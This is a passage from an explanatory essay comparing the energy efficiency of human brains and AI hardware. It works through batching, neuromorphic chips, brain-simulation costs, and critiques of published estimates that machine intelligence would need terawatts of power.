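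Altman also proposed a narrower comparison between the energy a trained model needs to answer a question and the energy a person needs. He said that AI has "probably" already caught up by this measure. TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* objects that he seems to count a person's whole life but not the model's training. The objection is right if he meant that. If he meant to leave out learning on both sides, his claim is correct for an average query whenever a person would need more than about a minute to answer, counting the energy used by the whole brain. For an answer with long reasoning, which uses 3.91 watt-hours, the threshold is about 12 minutes.

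Some people also count the sunlight that grows our food as part of the energy humans use. A solar panel turns roughly 20 per cent of the light it receives into electricity, while a crop may store only 1 per cent. A joule of plant food therefore takes about 20 times as much sunlight as a joule of electricity from the panel, and a joule of meat takes more. This difference could matter to someone deciding how to use land, but it comes from the inefficiency of photosynthesis rather than that of brains.

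### Emissions from writing and illustrating

Tomlinson and colleagues compared carbon emissions instead of energy. They took the average annual emissions of a person in the United States, about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and counted the share for the time spent writing. At 300 words an hour, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes, which comes to about 1,400 grams. For a person in India, whose annual emissions are about 1.9 tonnes, it is 180 grams. They estimated that AI systems emit one or two grams per page, including a share of the emissions from training. They concluded that emissions are 130 to 1,500 times as high when a person writes a page as when AI does, and 310 to 2,900 times as high for an image.

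The calculation assigns part of the emissions from the writer's heating, driving and shopping to the page. If an AI system writes the page and the writer spends the 50 minutes on something else, the 1,400 grams are still emitted, and the AI system adds one or two more. The study's ratios would describe a real saving only if using AI meant there were fewer people, or that people consumed less.

The study also assumes that the machine does the whole job. If an American spends ten minutes writing the prompt and correcting the result, those ten minutes account for about 285 grams of emissions by the study's method. AI then reduces the emissions per page by a factor of about 5 instead of several hundred.

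Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that AI can't replace people in every task and that their analysis leaves out rebound effects, such as people producing more text because it has become easier. They also give a comparison that avoids most of the problem of counting emissions from the writer's daily life. Running a laptop for the time a person takes to write the page causes about 27 grams of emissions, more than ten times as much as the AI system. Emissions fall if the writer gets the page from an AI system and then switches the laptop off, but rise by a gram or two if the writer keeps using it for something else.

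## Why are brains slow and frugal, and chips fast and power-hungry?

A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times per second, and the fastest axons carry spikes at about 100 metres per second. The chips that run AI models run at more than a billion clock cycles per second, and signals travel along their wires at roughly half the speed of light. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell concludes from such figures that the brain is a million times slower than a digital computer.

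Yet a large language model on ordinary hardware writes perhaps ten times as fast as a good typist, not a million times. A chip uses up most of its speed reusing relatively few circuits to do work that a brain spreads over trillions of synapses.

### Where the speed goes

A synapse both stores a strength and applies it, so all of the brain's synapses can work at once. A chip has far fewer arithmetic circuits than a large model has parameters, so it has to fetch the parameters from memory in small portions and put each portion through the same circuits.

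Nvidia's H100 chip can read its main memory at up to 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading all 80 gigabytes once takes at least 24 milliseconds. Storing the contents of a brain's synapses would take more than 700 of these chips. Even if they all read at the same time, one pass through the whole memory would still take at least 24 milliseconds, or at least 24 million clock cycles.

Cannell estimates that a signal in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds to get from one stage of processing to the next, so 100 stages would take a second. With 100 layers, the artificial network would take 24 milliseconds. It would be only about 40 times as fast as the brain, even though its switches are a million times as fast.

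Engineers can recover some of the lost speed by keeping the parameters in faster memory on the chip. But *More than MACs* points out that each bit of this memory takes six transistors and a lot of space, and the H100 has only 50 megabytes of it in its main on-chip store. The company Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, which hold far more. In November 2024 it reported 969 tokens per second for the largest version of Llama 3.1, much faster than graphics chips usually run a model of that size. However, this approach takes much more silicon for each copy of the model.

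### Switching energy and data movement

A transistor switches when charge flows onto it or off it. The power that a chip uses for switching is approximately

P = αCV²f,

where C is the capacitance of all its transistors and wires (how much charge they hold per volt), V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency and α is the fraction that charges up in an average cycle. The voltage is squared because a higher voltage moves more charge and also puts more energy into each unit of charge.

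Doubling a chip's clock frequency alone doubles its power use but leaves the energy per operation unchanged. In practice, transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster. If the voltage had to double too, the chip would use eight times as much power and four times as much energy per operation. This is why chip designers now mostly add circuits instead of raising the frequency.

A spike uses far more energy than switching a transistor. Cannell estimates that switching a transistor in a 2021 graphics chip moves a few hundred electrons at about 1 volt, which takes roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules that Lennie estimates for a cortical spike release up to 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, about five million times as much. The brain uses little power because it produces few spikes and each one reaches thousands of synapses.

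| | Events per second | Energy per event | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes in the human cortex | 3 × 10⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ J | 0.7 W |
| Switches in a chip with 10 billion transistors | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 250 W |

The table is based on Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second and the assumption that half of the transistors switch in each cycle, at a billion cycles per second.

Chips also use a lot of energy to move data. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the root of AI's inefficiency, because fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic with it. In Cannell's example, a graphics chip reads the 10¹⁵ bits of a brain-sized network from memory 3 centimetres away. At 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, a realistic figure for the wires in present chips, reading them all once takes 3,000 joules, and doing so 100 times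 per second would take 300 kilowatts.

In a brain, synapse strengths stay in place and only the neurons' outputs travel. Because a neuron has up to about 10,000 connections, Cannell estimates that the brain moves about 10,000 times less data over long distances.

### A brain sped up a thousandfold

Cannell also considers a device built like a brain, with artificial synapses that store strengths and do the arithmetic, running on 10 watts at the brain's speed. He assumes it already uses about as little energy per operation as possible, so its power consumption would rise in proportion to its speed.

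| Speed | Steps per second | Power | Energy for one hour's worth of human-speed thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a brain | 1,000 | 10 W | 10 Wh |
| 1,000 times as fast | 1 million | 10 kW | 10 Wh |
| 1 million times as fast | 1 billion | 10 MW | 10 Wh |

The last column shows that the faster devices don't waste energy, because they also do more thinking. In an hour, the 10-kilowatt device would do 1,000 hours' worth of thinking and use a dollar's worth of electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

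Heat is a bigger problem. A 10-kilowatt device the size of a brain would release about as much heat per square centimetre as a graphics chip. Cannell calculates that at 10 megawatts it would be hotter than the surface of the sun, assuming it stays small and loses heat only by radiation. Engineers could instead spread the device over a building and cool it with water. A signal travelling at half the speed of light crosses 100 metres in 0.7 microseconds, fast enough for a million steps per second but not a billion.

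An animal could not use this solution. A person with a 10-kilowatt brain would have to eat as much as 100 ordinary people. Cannell therefore thinks brains are slow because slowness saves energy.

This explains the average firing rate better than the maximum. Many neurons can fire a hundred times per second or more, but the average cortical neuron fires far less often. So brains leave most of their available speed unused, as we would expect if energy is the limit. The maximum of about 1,000 spikes per second has more to do with ion channels, which take a fraction of a millisecond to open and close, so more energy would not let a neuron fire a million times per second.

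Cannell also argues that slowness is a good choice even for an engineer. With a fixed amount of power, a device can move only so many bits per second, so it can read a huge memory slowly or a small one quickly. He considers the huge memory more useful because a learner has to store what it has observed. He estimates that a person's senses deliver about 10¹⁵ bits in a lifetime, after compression, and that the synapses can store about the same amount, which he thinks is probably not a coincidence.

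### What can a brain do in a hundred steps?

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that slow neurons limit how a brain can work. In *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987), Feldman, Fanty and colleagues call this the hundred-step rule. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds per operation, so the brain has time for only about a hundred operations in a row. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps and were far less general. Feldman and colleagues concluded that the brain must do a great many things at once.

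Cannell uses similar figures to argue that brains reach an answer in nearly the fewest steps possible. By his count, recognising an image takes between a dozen and a hundred steps. If no method needs fewer, even a superintelligent machine could not think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same hardware.

The obvious reply is that evolution could only find methods that work on slow hardware. Suppose you need the square root of an eight-digit number. A device with time for only one or two steps has to look it up in a table with up to 90 million entries. If it has time for a few dozen steps, it can start with a guess, average it with the number divided by the guess, and repeat until the result stops changing. This method needs almost no memory and far fewer parts. A chip can take 500 million steps in half a second, so it can use methods that would take a brain weeks.

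The hundred-step rule shows that fast recognition is possible with few steps, and the success of artificial networks with many parallel units suggests that Feldman and colleagues were right about how to achieve it. But Cannell's evidence comes mainly from vision, which animals have had hundreds of millions of years to improve. He leaves out tasks such as multiplying large numbers, where he thinks there is quite a strong case that brains are inefficient. Nobody knows how many other mental tasks could be solved by a long series of steps, with little done in parallel, that brains are too slow to carry out.

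The rule also applies only to tasks people can do in half a second. Someone who thinks about a problem for an hour has time for hundreds of thousands of steps. Language models that reason at length before answering also work through many steps in a row, with each token depending on the ones before it.

Feldman and colleagues warned against overstating the importance of fast switches. They noted that electronic switches were a million times faster than neurons, but a neuron can connect to thousands of others, while a circuit on a conventional chip rarely fed more than about six.

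### Why language models answer many people at once

When a chip has loaded some of a model's parameters, it can use them for several requests before it loads the next ones. This is called batching. *More than MACs* approximates the energy per token as

E(b) = (mb + k)/b,

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy for loading the parameters once and m is the energy for each request's own calculations. With one request, E is m + k. As the batch grows, the share of k for each request shrinks towards zero.

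For a rough example, take a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters on one H100 that draws 700 watts. Loading the parameters takes 21 milliseconds, so k is about 15 joules. If the chip achieves 40 per cent of its rated arithmetic speed, each request's own calculations take 0.35 milliseconds per token, so m is about 0.25 joules. With two tokens per word, this gives:

| Requests in the batch | Energy per word | Tokens per second for each user |
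|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 J | 46 |
| 4 | 8 J | 44 |
| 16 | 2.3 J | 37 |
| 64 | 1.0 J | 23 |

A speaker's brain uses 6 joules per word. Counting only the chip, the model uses five times as much when it serves a single user, but less than the brain when it serves about six or more users at once. Language models looked so frugal in the previous section's comparison of energy per word because of batching, which is the processing of several users' requests together.

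Batching saves energy but makes each user wait longer. In the example, going from 1 to 64 requests halves the speed for each user. A user may also have to wait for a batch to start. *More than MACs* reports that, for the 12 models it examined, very large batches added delay without saving much more energy. Each request also needs memory for its own text, which limits how many requests fit on a chip.

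People who compare a chatbot's power with a brain's often overlook batching. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* states that a conversation with a model such as ChatGPT takes at least 100 times as much power as a brain. That may be true of the group of chips that runs the model, but those chips process many other people's conversations at the same time.

Cannell estimates that a brain-sized network would need about 1,000 graphics chips just to hold its parameters, and that these chips could run about 1,000 copies of it in parallel, each using 1 kilowatt or less. Running only one copy would leave most of the arithmetic circuits waiting for data.

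*More than MACs* counts the brain's efficiency without batching as an advantage. This matters for a robot or a hearing aid, which serves one user and has to react at once, but much less for a company with millions of customers.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured the speed of human thought by how many bits per second people take in or produce when they perform a task. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

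They obtained similar figures for very different activities. In one record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits per second. The record holder for memorising binary digits took in about 5 bits per second. Some of their figures are higher, including 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, so 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

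Zheng and Meister estimate that the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, about 100 million times the 10 bits per second that behaviour uses. They say they can't explain why the brain needs billions of neurons to handle such a low rate. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't.

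Critics mainly question what the figure leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that let us stand, walk and recover from a trip, though he accepted the figure for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture ten times a second takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each.

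Paradromics' calculation is too high because joints move together, and an elbow's position is easy to predict from where it was a tenth of a second earlier. Sauerbrei's objection is stronger, but it concerns what the rate is meant to measure. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only what changes the outcome of a task. In typing, that includes which key is pressed but not how hard.

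For the same reason, 10 bits per second doesn't measure how much the brain computes. A chess player may think for ten minutes and then choose one of 30 moves. That choice conveys about 5 bits, and would convey the same amount if a supercomputer had made it.

If the low rate also applies to what people learn, it casts doubt on Cannell's match between experience and memory. At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in about 2 × 10¹⁰ bits (2.5 gigabytes) in 64 years. That is less than a twenty-thousandth of the lowest estimate of what the synapses can store.

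Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning adds little. In one experiment, researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens needed to learn only about 2 bits, because the stripes narrowed the range of angles from 180 degrees to 40. But this covers only one simple property of what the kittens saw, so it can't show how much an animal learns without noticing when it gets to know thousands of objects and places.

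At 5 bits per word, the figure used for the typist, the language model in the batching example produces about 115 bits per second for a single user, or 57 for each of 64 users. Cerebras's 969 tokens per second would be about 2,400 bits per second. These rates, which don't measure the quality of the text, are 6 to 240 times an advanced typist's, and one installation can write for many people at once.

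### Can engineers copy the brain's methods?

To save energy, engineers have tried to copy at least four features of brains: memory placed beside computation, activity only when signals arrive, low precision, and tolerance of noise. Chips with some of these features are called neuromorphic.

Low precision needs no special hardware, since many AI chips already calculate with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. These also take less energy to move.

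IBM's NorthPole chip computes at low precision and has memory beside each of its computing cores, but doesn't use spikes. In 2023 Dharmendra Modha and colleagues reported that it classified images with a standard network, ResNet-50, using about a twenty-fifth of the energy of a graphics chip made with a similar manufacturing process. This is good evidence that avoiding data movement saves energy. However, the chip has only 224 megabytes of memory, so holding a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters would take over 300 of them.

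Intel's Loihi chips also use spikes, and each part is active only when a spike arrives. In 2018 Peter Blouw and colleagues tested the first version on recognising a spoken keyword, one recording at a time. Loihi used about 0.3 millijoules per recording, not counting the energy it uses when idle. A graphics chip used about 30 millijoules, 100 times as much, but a small chip designed for running neural networks used only about 1.5, or 5 times as much. The test also put the graphics chip at a disadvantage, because graphics chips are more efficient when they process many recordings together.

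Results for language models are more modest so far. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it used half as much energy as similar models on a small graphics chip and was up to three times as fast. The largest public models have over a thousand times as many parameters, and the advantage may not hold at that size.

Chiel and colleagues give a reason to expect larger savings from sparse activity. If every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, doubling the units in both layers quadruples the multiplications. In a brain, each neuron has a limited number of connections and few neurons are active at once, so energy use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. But they caution that sparse methods would bring minimal benefit on current AI chips, which are built to multiply large, full blocks of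 numbers. Models such as Kimi K2.5 partly avoid this problem by skipping whole blocks of parameters for each token.

The brain as a whole is a poor example of using energy only on demand, because its energy use is very stable, as Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) stress in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*. They suggest that it may save energy during active tasks by making good use of background activity at rest. If they are right, a chip that shuts down activity between tasks would work like individual neurons but not like the whole brain. They recommend borrowing principles from biology only where they help.

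Brains save energy by tolerating noise, which digital chips cannot easily copy. The Transmitter reports that up to 90 per cent of spikes that reach a synapse fail to release any transmitter. Each failure saves the energy that the receiving neuron would have used to respond. Digital chips spend energy on keeping 0s and 1s clearly apart, because a single wrong bit can crash a program. But an artificial neural network can tolerate small errors in its parameters, so engineers could run parts of it on less reliable, lower-voltage circuits.

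Saving energy by computing with imprecise analogue parts has a drawback, which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton described in 2022. If each device relies on the quirks of its own parts, the connection strengths it learns work only on that device. Hinton called this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Digital computers use more energy partly so that every chip gives the same result, which lets developers copy a trained model exactly and combine what several copies have learned.

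Suppose an analogue device needed 3.5 megawatt-hours to learn, as much energy as a human brain uses in 20 years. Training Grok 4 took roughly 400,000 megawatt-hours, enough to train about 114,000 such devices. A company that wanted more than 114,000 devices would use less energy for training if it trained one digital model and copied it, though the analogue devices might still use less energy when they run.

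The devices could teach one another, as people do, but this is slow. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters contains 8 × 10¹² bits. A computer can send them over a 100-gigabit connection in 80 seconds, but at 10 bits per second the same transfer would take 25,000 years. A student doesn't need to receive every connection strength in a teacher's brain to learn the same skill, but the difference in speed helps explain why developers accept power-hungry hardware in exchange for software they can copy.

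## Does the energy gap rule out machine intelligence?

The physicist Lawrence Krauss and the neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argue that, with present technology, a machine with human abilities would need more power than anyone can supply. Krauss estimated 10¹³ watts, and Stiefel and Coggan estimated between 10¹⁵ and 10²⁵ watts.

### Krauss's 10 terawatts

Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, estimated that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10¹³ watts). That was about half of what humanity consumed, and 10¹² times the 10 watts he assumed for a brain. The number of operations that computers perform per joule had been doubling about every three years. At that rate, closing the gap would take 40 doublings, or 120 years, and Krauss thought computers would have to work in an essentially different way to get that far.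 Despite these practical problems, he did not rule out thinking machines, and he saw no obstacle in principle to a self-aware one.

Krauss didn't explain where the 10 terawatts came from, so Sandberg worked backwards. Computers in use at the time averaged about 25 nanojoules (25 × 10⁻⁹ joules) per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Most published estimates for the brain are lower. The only one Sandberg found in that range is based on far more computing elements than the brain has neurons, possibly even single protein molecules. He added that graphics chips could already transcribe speech fairly well, which is a small part of what a brain does but surely more than a hundred-billionth of it.

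The average of 25 nanojoules also includes many old and inefficient machines. A good graphics chip of the time used only 0.04 nanojoules per FLOP. Such chips would draw 40 kilowatts to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the central estimate in Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy.

Sandberg also disputed the rate of progress. He cited Koomey's law, an observed trend in which the energy per operation halves every 1.57 years. At that rate, 40 doublings of efficiency would take 63 years. Krauss's figure described the previous decade, while Koomey's covered a much longer period, so both may be right. Krauss calculated when a computer would use as little power as a brain, but a machine could be worth running long before that. Twenty doublings would cut its power use from 10 terawatts to 10 megawatts.

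Sandberg mainly objected to the assumption that a machine needs as much computation as a brain to do the same mental work. Simpler models of neurons might reduce the power needed by a factor of 100, and special-purpose chips by another factor of 10 to 100. Together these would reduce Krauss's 10 terawatts to between 1 and 10 gigawatts. A machine that doesn't imitate neurons might need far less. Sandberg mentioned a program that learned to solve verbal analogies in 85 minutes, from 1.6 billion snippets of text, while children take years. The task was narrow, and learning faster doesn't necessarily take less energy, but the program shows that a machine can learn by a very different process.

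Sandberg doesn't estimate how much power an intelligent machine would need, because he thinks nobody can calculate it before understanding intelligence. His reply removes the reason to believe that the machine would need 10 terawatts, but it doesn't show that it could run on much less.

### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Stiefel and Coggan start from a simulation run by the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. The project modelled 10 million cortical neurons on a supercomputer, using about 270 kilowatts. The computer took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity, about 30,000 times slower than living tissue.

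Stiefel and Coggan scale this up by the number of neurons. A whole mouse brain, with 10⁸ neurons, would take 2.7 megawatts, and a human brain, with 1,000 times as many, would take 2.7 gigawatts. They divide this by the 12 watts they assume for a living brain, then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation is so slow. The correction for slowness is right, since a fair comparison needs the energy for the same second of brain activity. They call the result f and put it into what they name the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

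E = E_brain × f × G × s.

Here E is the power the machine needs, E_brain is 12 watts, G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to exceed, and s is the factor by which it has to exceed that intelligence. They set s to 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one. They try both 8 billion and 1 for G.

Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10⁸, but the paper reports 9 × 10⁸, which would be right for a 3-watt brain. The table shows how this error affects the rest of the calculation.

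| Quantity | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation's power relative to a brain's | 9 × 10⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁸ |
| The same at the brain's speed (f) | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 6.8 × 10¹² |
| Power to exceed one person | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ W |
| Power to exceed 8 billion people | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W | 1.9 × 10²⁴ W |

The correction divides every result by four, but the machine would still be impractical. Exceeding one person would take 200 times the generating capacity of the United States, which was 1.2 × 10¹² watts, and exceeding everyone would take about half a per cent of the sun's output.

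The factors G and s are easy to dispute, but the conclusion depends on f. Stiefel and Coggan multiply by the whole population, although they concede that ten people together don't produce ten times the thought of one. With G and s both set to 1, a machine that only equalled one person would still need 8 × 10¹³ watts, almost 70 times the American capacity.

### Simulating a brain and doing its work

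The factor f applies only if equal intelligence requires "the same magnitude of complexity of computations per time", as Stiefel and Coggan put it. They compare thinking to pulling a cart. An ox and a car are built differently, but they do the same work to pull the cart a given distance.

The comparison works better as an argument against them. A car can pull the cart without imitating the ox's muscles, whereas a computer that simulated every muscle fibre would use a great deal of energy without moving the cart. The Blue Brain figure is likewise the energy needed to simulate the brain's biology, which machine intelligence may not require.

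Their method also gives the absurd result that computers are vastly more efficient than brains if we apply it in the other direction. Suppose a person could work out one of the Frontier supercomputer's operations per minute on paper, which is generous. Reproducing the 1.685 × 10¹⁸ operations Frontier performs in a second would then take 10²⁰ seconds of human effort. At 20 watts per brain, that is 2 × 10²¹ joules, about 10¹⁴ times the 21 million joules Frontier uses in that second. Both calculations show only that brains and computers are inefficient at imitating each other's parts.

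If a faithful simulation of a brain would be intelligent, the energy it uses is enough for intelligence, but a different method may need much less. Stiefel and Coggan instead treat their figure as a minimum, because the Blue Brain model leaves out learning and much of the cell's chemistry. Simulating these too would take more energy, but a machine that works differently might not need them. Stiefel and Coggan also appeal to the "basic thermodynamics of computation", but their calculation uses no thermodynamic limit, and its value of f comes from one program running on one supercomputer.

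Other simulations use far less energy because they include less detail. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. When the neurons fired an average of 7 times per second, one second of activity took 65 seconds to compute. If each chip drew 400 watts, including its share of the rest of the computer, simulating that second used about 3.6 × 10⁸ joules. Stiefel and Coggan's extrapolation gives 7.8 × 10¹³ joules, about 200,000 times as much, for roughly the same number of neurons.

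This doesn't show that simple neurons are enough for intelligence. Lu and colleagues left learning and the delays between neurons out of their model, and its neurons had at most about 1,000 synapses on average, while real ones can have 10,000. The model also couldn't process pictures and rate them itself. In the main test, they fed it activity derived from scans of a man's brain as he rated pictures, and the model's activity then predicted his ratings moderately well, with a correlation of 0.575.

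The energy a simulation uses also depends on its software. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists two simulations on Japan's K computer. The earlier one took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 1.86 billion neurons. The later one took 322 seconds for 6.04 billion neurons, on fewer processors. Per synapse, the later simulation used about 1/22 of the computer time, although the two networks differed, so better software may not explain all of the saving.

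Supercomputers are also poorly suited to simulating brains. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. The program sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the peak speed of the processors it used. One reason is that neurons send many tiny messages to scattered places, while the machine's network works best with large ones. Feng and colleagues calculate that an average message of 357 bytes would use about 4.4 per cent of a link's capacity. Some of the energy used in such simulations is therefore due to the mismatch between a brain's wiring and a supercomputer's, which a purpose-built machine could avoid.

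Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's biology, but insist that it must still carry out the same amount of computation. They argue that a single neuron does so much complex processing that simplified units in a simplified arrangement are unlikely to be enough. They allow that dropping the precise biological detail might cut the power needed by a factor of 1,000, but say this would reduce the problem without solving it. On their published figures, however, that cut would bring the power needed to exceed one person's intelligence down to 9.7 × 10¹¹ watts, slightly below American generating capacity. With the arithmetic corrected, it would be a fifth of that capacity. Nobody would build such a machine, but it would be physically possible.

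Their premise would be more plausible with evidence that the brain's methods need about as little computation as any method could, but they offer none. They dismiss "clever algorithms" as not robust, flexible or adaptable. That was a fair description of many programs, but it doesn't show that every possible program has these faults. They also don't think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and suggest that engineers might build it from organic molecules arranged on the same principles as living cells.

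### The claim that AI needs 2.7 billion watts

Popular writing has since presented the 2.7 gigawatts as a measurement. Geeks Around Globe's *Your Brain Uses 12 Watts*, a 2025 online article, states in its full headline that AI needs 2.7 billion watts "and still falls behind". According to the article, the Blue Brain Project found that simulating a human brain took this much power. The project never simulated a human brain; it used 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons, and Stiefel and Coggan multiplied that power by 10,000 to estimate what a whole brain would need.

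The headline also confuses brain simulation with AI. According to the same article, a ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours, which a 2.7-gigawatt machine would use in less than half a millionth of a second.

Chiel, Coggan and their colleagues have also reused the result, writing that the Erasi calculation "has initially shown" that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. This claim is narrower than the original, which was about building a superintelligence. It is also more defensible, at least for a simulation as detailed as Blue Brain's. But "shown" is too strong for a result that depends so heavily on assumptions that Stiefel and Coggan had invited readers to replace with better ones.

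### The equation and the machines of 2026

We can test the premise against existing machines. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. This excludes cooling, and Epoch AI says such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The Blue Brain simulation of 10 million neurons would need about 8 gigawatts to run in real time. By Stiefel and Coggan's method, this data centre could therefore match about 1.3 million neurons, slightly more than a honeybee has.

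The prediction for single tasks is just as far off. Students have an average of 12 minutes for each AIME problem. With the corrected value of f, the equation gives 1.6 × 10¹³ watt-hours for a machine to match 12 minutes of human thought, but the best models in Yang and Armour's study needed at most 50 watt-hours per correct answer. The equation overestimates the energy by a factor of at least 10¹¹.

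Stiefel and Coggan would not accept this as evidence. They exclude success in limited domains, such as solving a maze or producing text, and say that a machine equals human intelligence only if it replicates our highest abilities, including agency and adaptation. Excluding a single skill is reasonable, since a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but isn't intelligent. The exclusion is harder to defend when one model can write programs, solve mathematics problems and answer questions about law. Coding agents also choose their own steps and correct their mistakes, which takes some agency and adaptation.

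People still disagree about whether any AI system has general intelligence, and Stiefel and Coggan may be right that superintelligence is a long way off. But to support their energy argument, they need to explain why the remaining abilities should take as much computation as simulating a brain, when so many others have not.

### What the electricity costs

Suppose a machine does a person's mental work at the same speed, but uses F times as much power as a 20-watt brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 0.2 × F cents per hour.

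| Times the brain's power | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 kW | $2 |
| 10,000 | 200 kW | $20 |
| 1 million | 20 MW | $2,000 |
| 10¹² | 20 TW | $2 billion |

The electricity for a machine that uses 1,000 times the brain's power costs less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. At 10,000 times, it costs more than many workers earn but less than employers pay most engineers or lawyers. A company that pays someone $100 an hour could afford the electricity for a machine that uses up to 50,000 times the brain's power. An energy gap of three or four orders of magnitude therefore wouldn't stop people from using such machines.

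Electricity is only part of the expense. If an H100 chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, it costs about 70 cents an hour to own, ten times the price of the electricity for its 700 watts. A 20-kilowatt machine with 28 of these chips would cost about $20 an hour for the chips and $2 for the power. At 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's power, the chips would cost about $200 an hour, which could make the machine too expensive for most jobs. The price and supply of chips would then limit its use before the price of electricity did.

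### Where energy does limit AI

Energy matters more for how many such machines can run at once. At 20 kilowatts each, a data centre with 1 gigawatt for its computers could run 50,000 of them. The generating capacity of the United States would support 60 million, if nobody used electricity for anything else. Replacing the mental work of all 8 billion people would take 160 terawatts, many times what humanity uses. Machines as efficient as brains would need only 0.16 terawatts. Engineers who want AI to do a large share of the world's work therefore have a good reason to copy whatever makes brains efficient, even though a less efficient machine could be just as intelligent.

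Electricity supply already affects how fast companies can build data centres. Quartz (2026) reports that projects planned at the start of 2026 could add more than 20 gigawatts of capacity worldwide, and questions whether the wires, transformers and power stations will be ready. In Virginia, regulators have approved a rate class that requires very large customers to pay for at least 85 per cent of the distribution and transmission capacity they contract for, whether or not they use it.

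The computing capacity of AI data centres can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Seven more years at that rate would multiply it by about 4,000. Even if chips became twice as efficient every two years, a site that now needs 1 gigawatt would then need over 360 gigawatts, almost a third of American generating capacity. The largest site that Epoch AI lists for 2028, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, will have about 2.3 gigawatts.

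The size of a site also limits training. By the rough estimate given earlier, training Grok 4 took 400,000 megawatt-hours, which the New Carlisle site could supply in 16 days at full power. A run that used 100 times as much energy would take the site more than four years. Developers could spread the work over several sites or find methods that need less computation, but they couldn't simply keep increasing the energy.

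Energy is a much tighter limit for robots, because they have to carry their supply. Suppose a walking robot has a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, which weighs roughly 10 kilograms. Even if the robot used no energy to move, a 20-kilowatt computer would drain the battery in six minutes, and a single H100 in less than three hours. A 20-watt computer could run for 100 hours. The robot could run most of its computation in a data centre, but it would have to wait for each reply and would need its own computer to keep its balance when the connection failed.

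## What does evolution's success show about building intelligence?

The human brain is an existence proof that a physical system weighing about 1.4 kilograms and running on about 20 watts can have human intelligence, so intelligence doesn't require gigawatts. It doesn't show whether engineers can work out how to build such a system, how long that would take, whether silicon would do or how much it would cost. Similarly, the sun proves that sustained nuclear fusion is possible, and physicists have understood roughly how it works since the 1930s, but no fusion power station supplies a grid.

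*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines an argument, made by both Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, that building intelligence is feasible and not just possible. They argue that evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error. Since engineers can plan ahead and already do better than evolution in some areas, they can probably produce intelligence too, and before long.

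The more promising version of the argument is that evolution's success suggests building intelligence is not very hard. This version doesn't require engineers to repeat what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that simulating the evolution of nervous systems would take more computing power than another century of Moore's law would provide, unless someone found a way to do it with far less computation.

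### Would we notice if evolution had been lucky?

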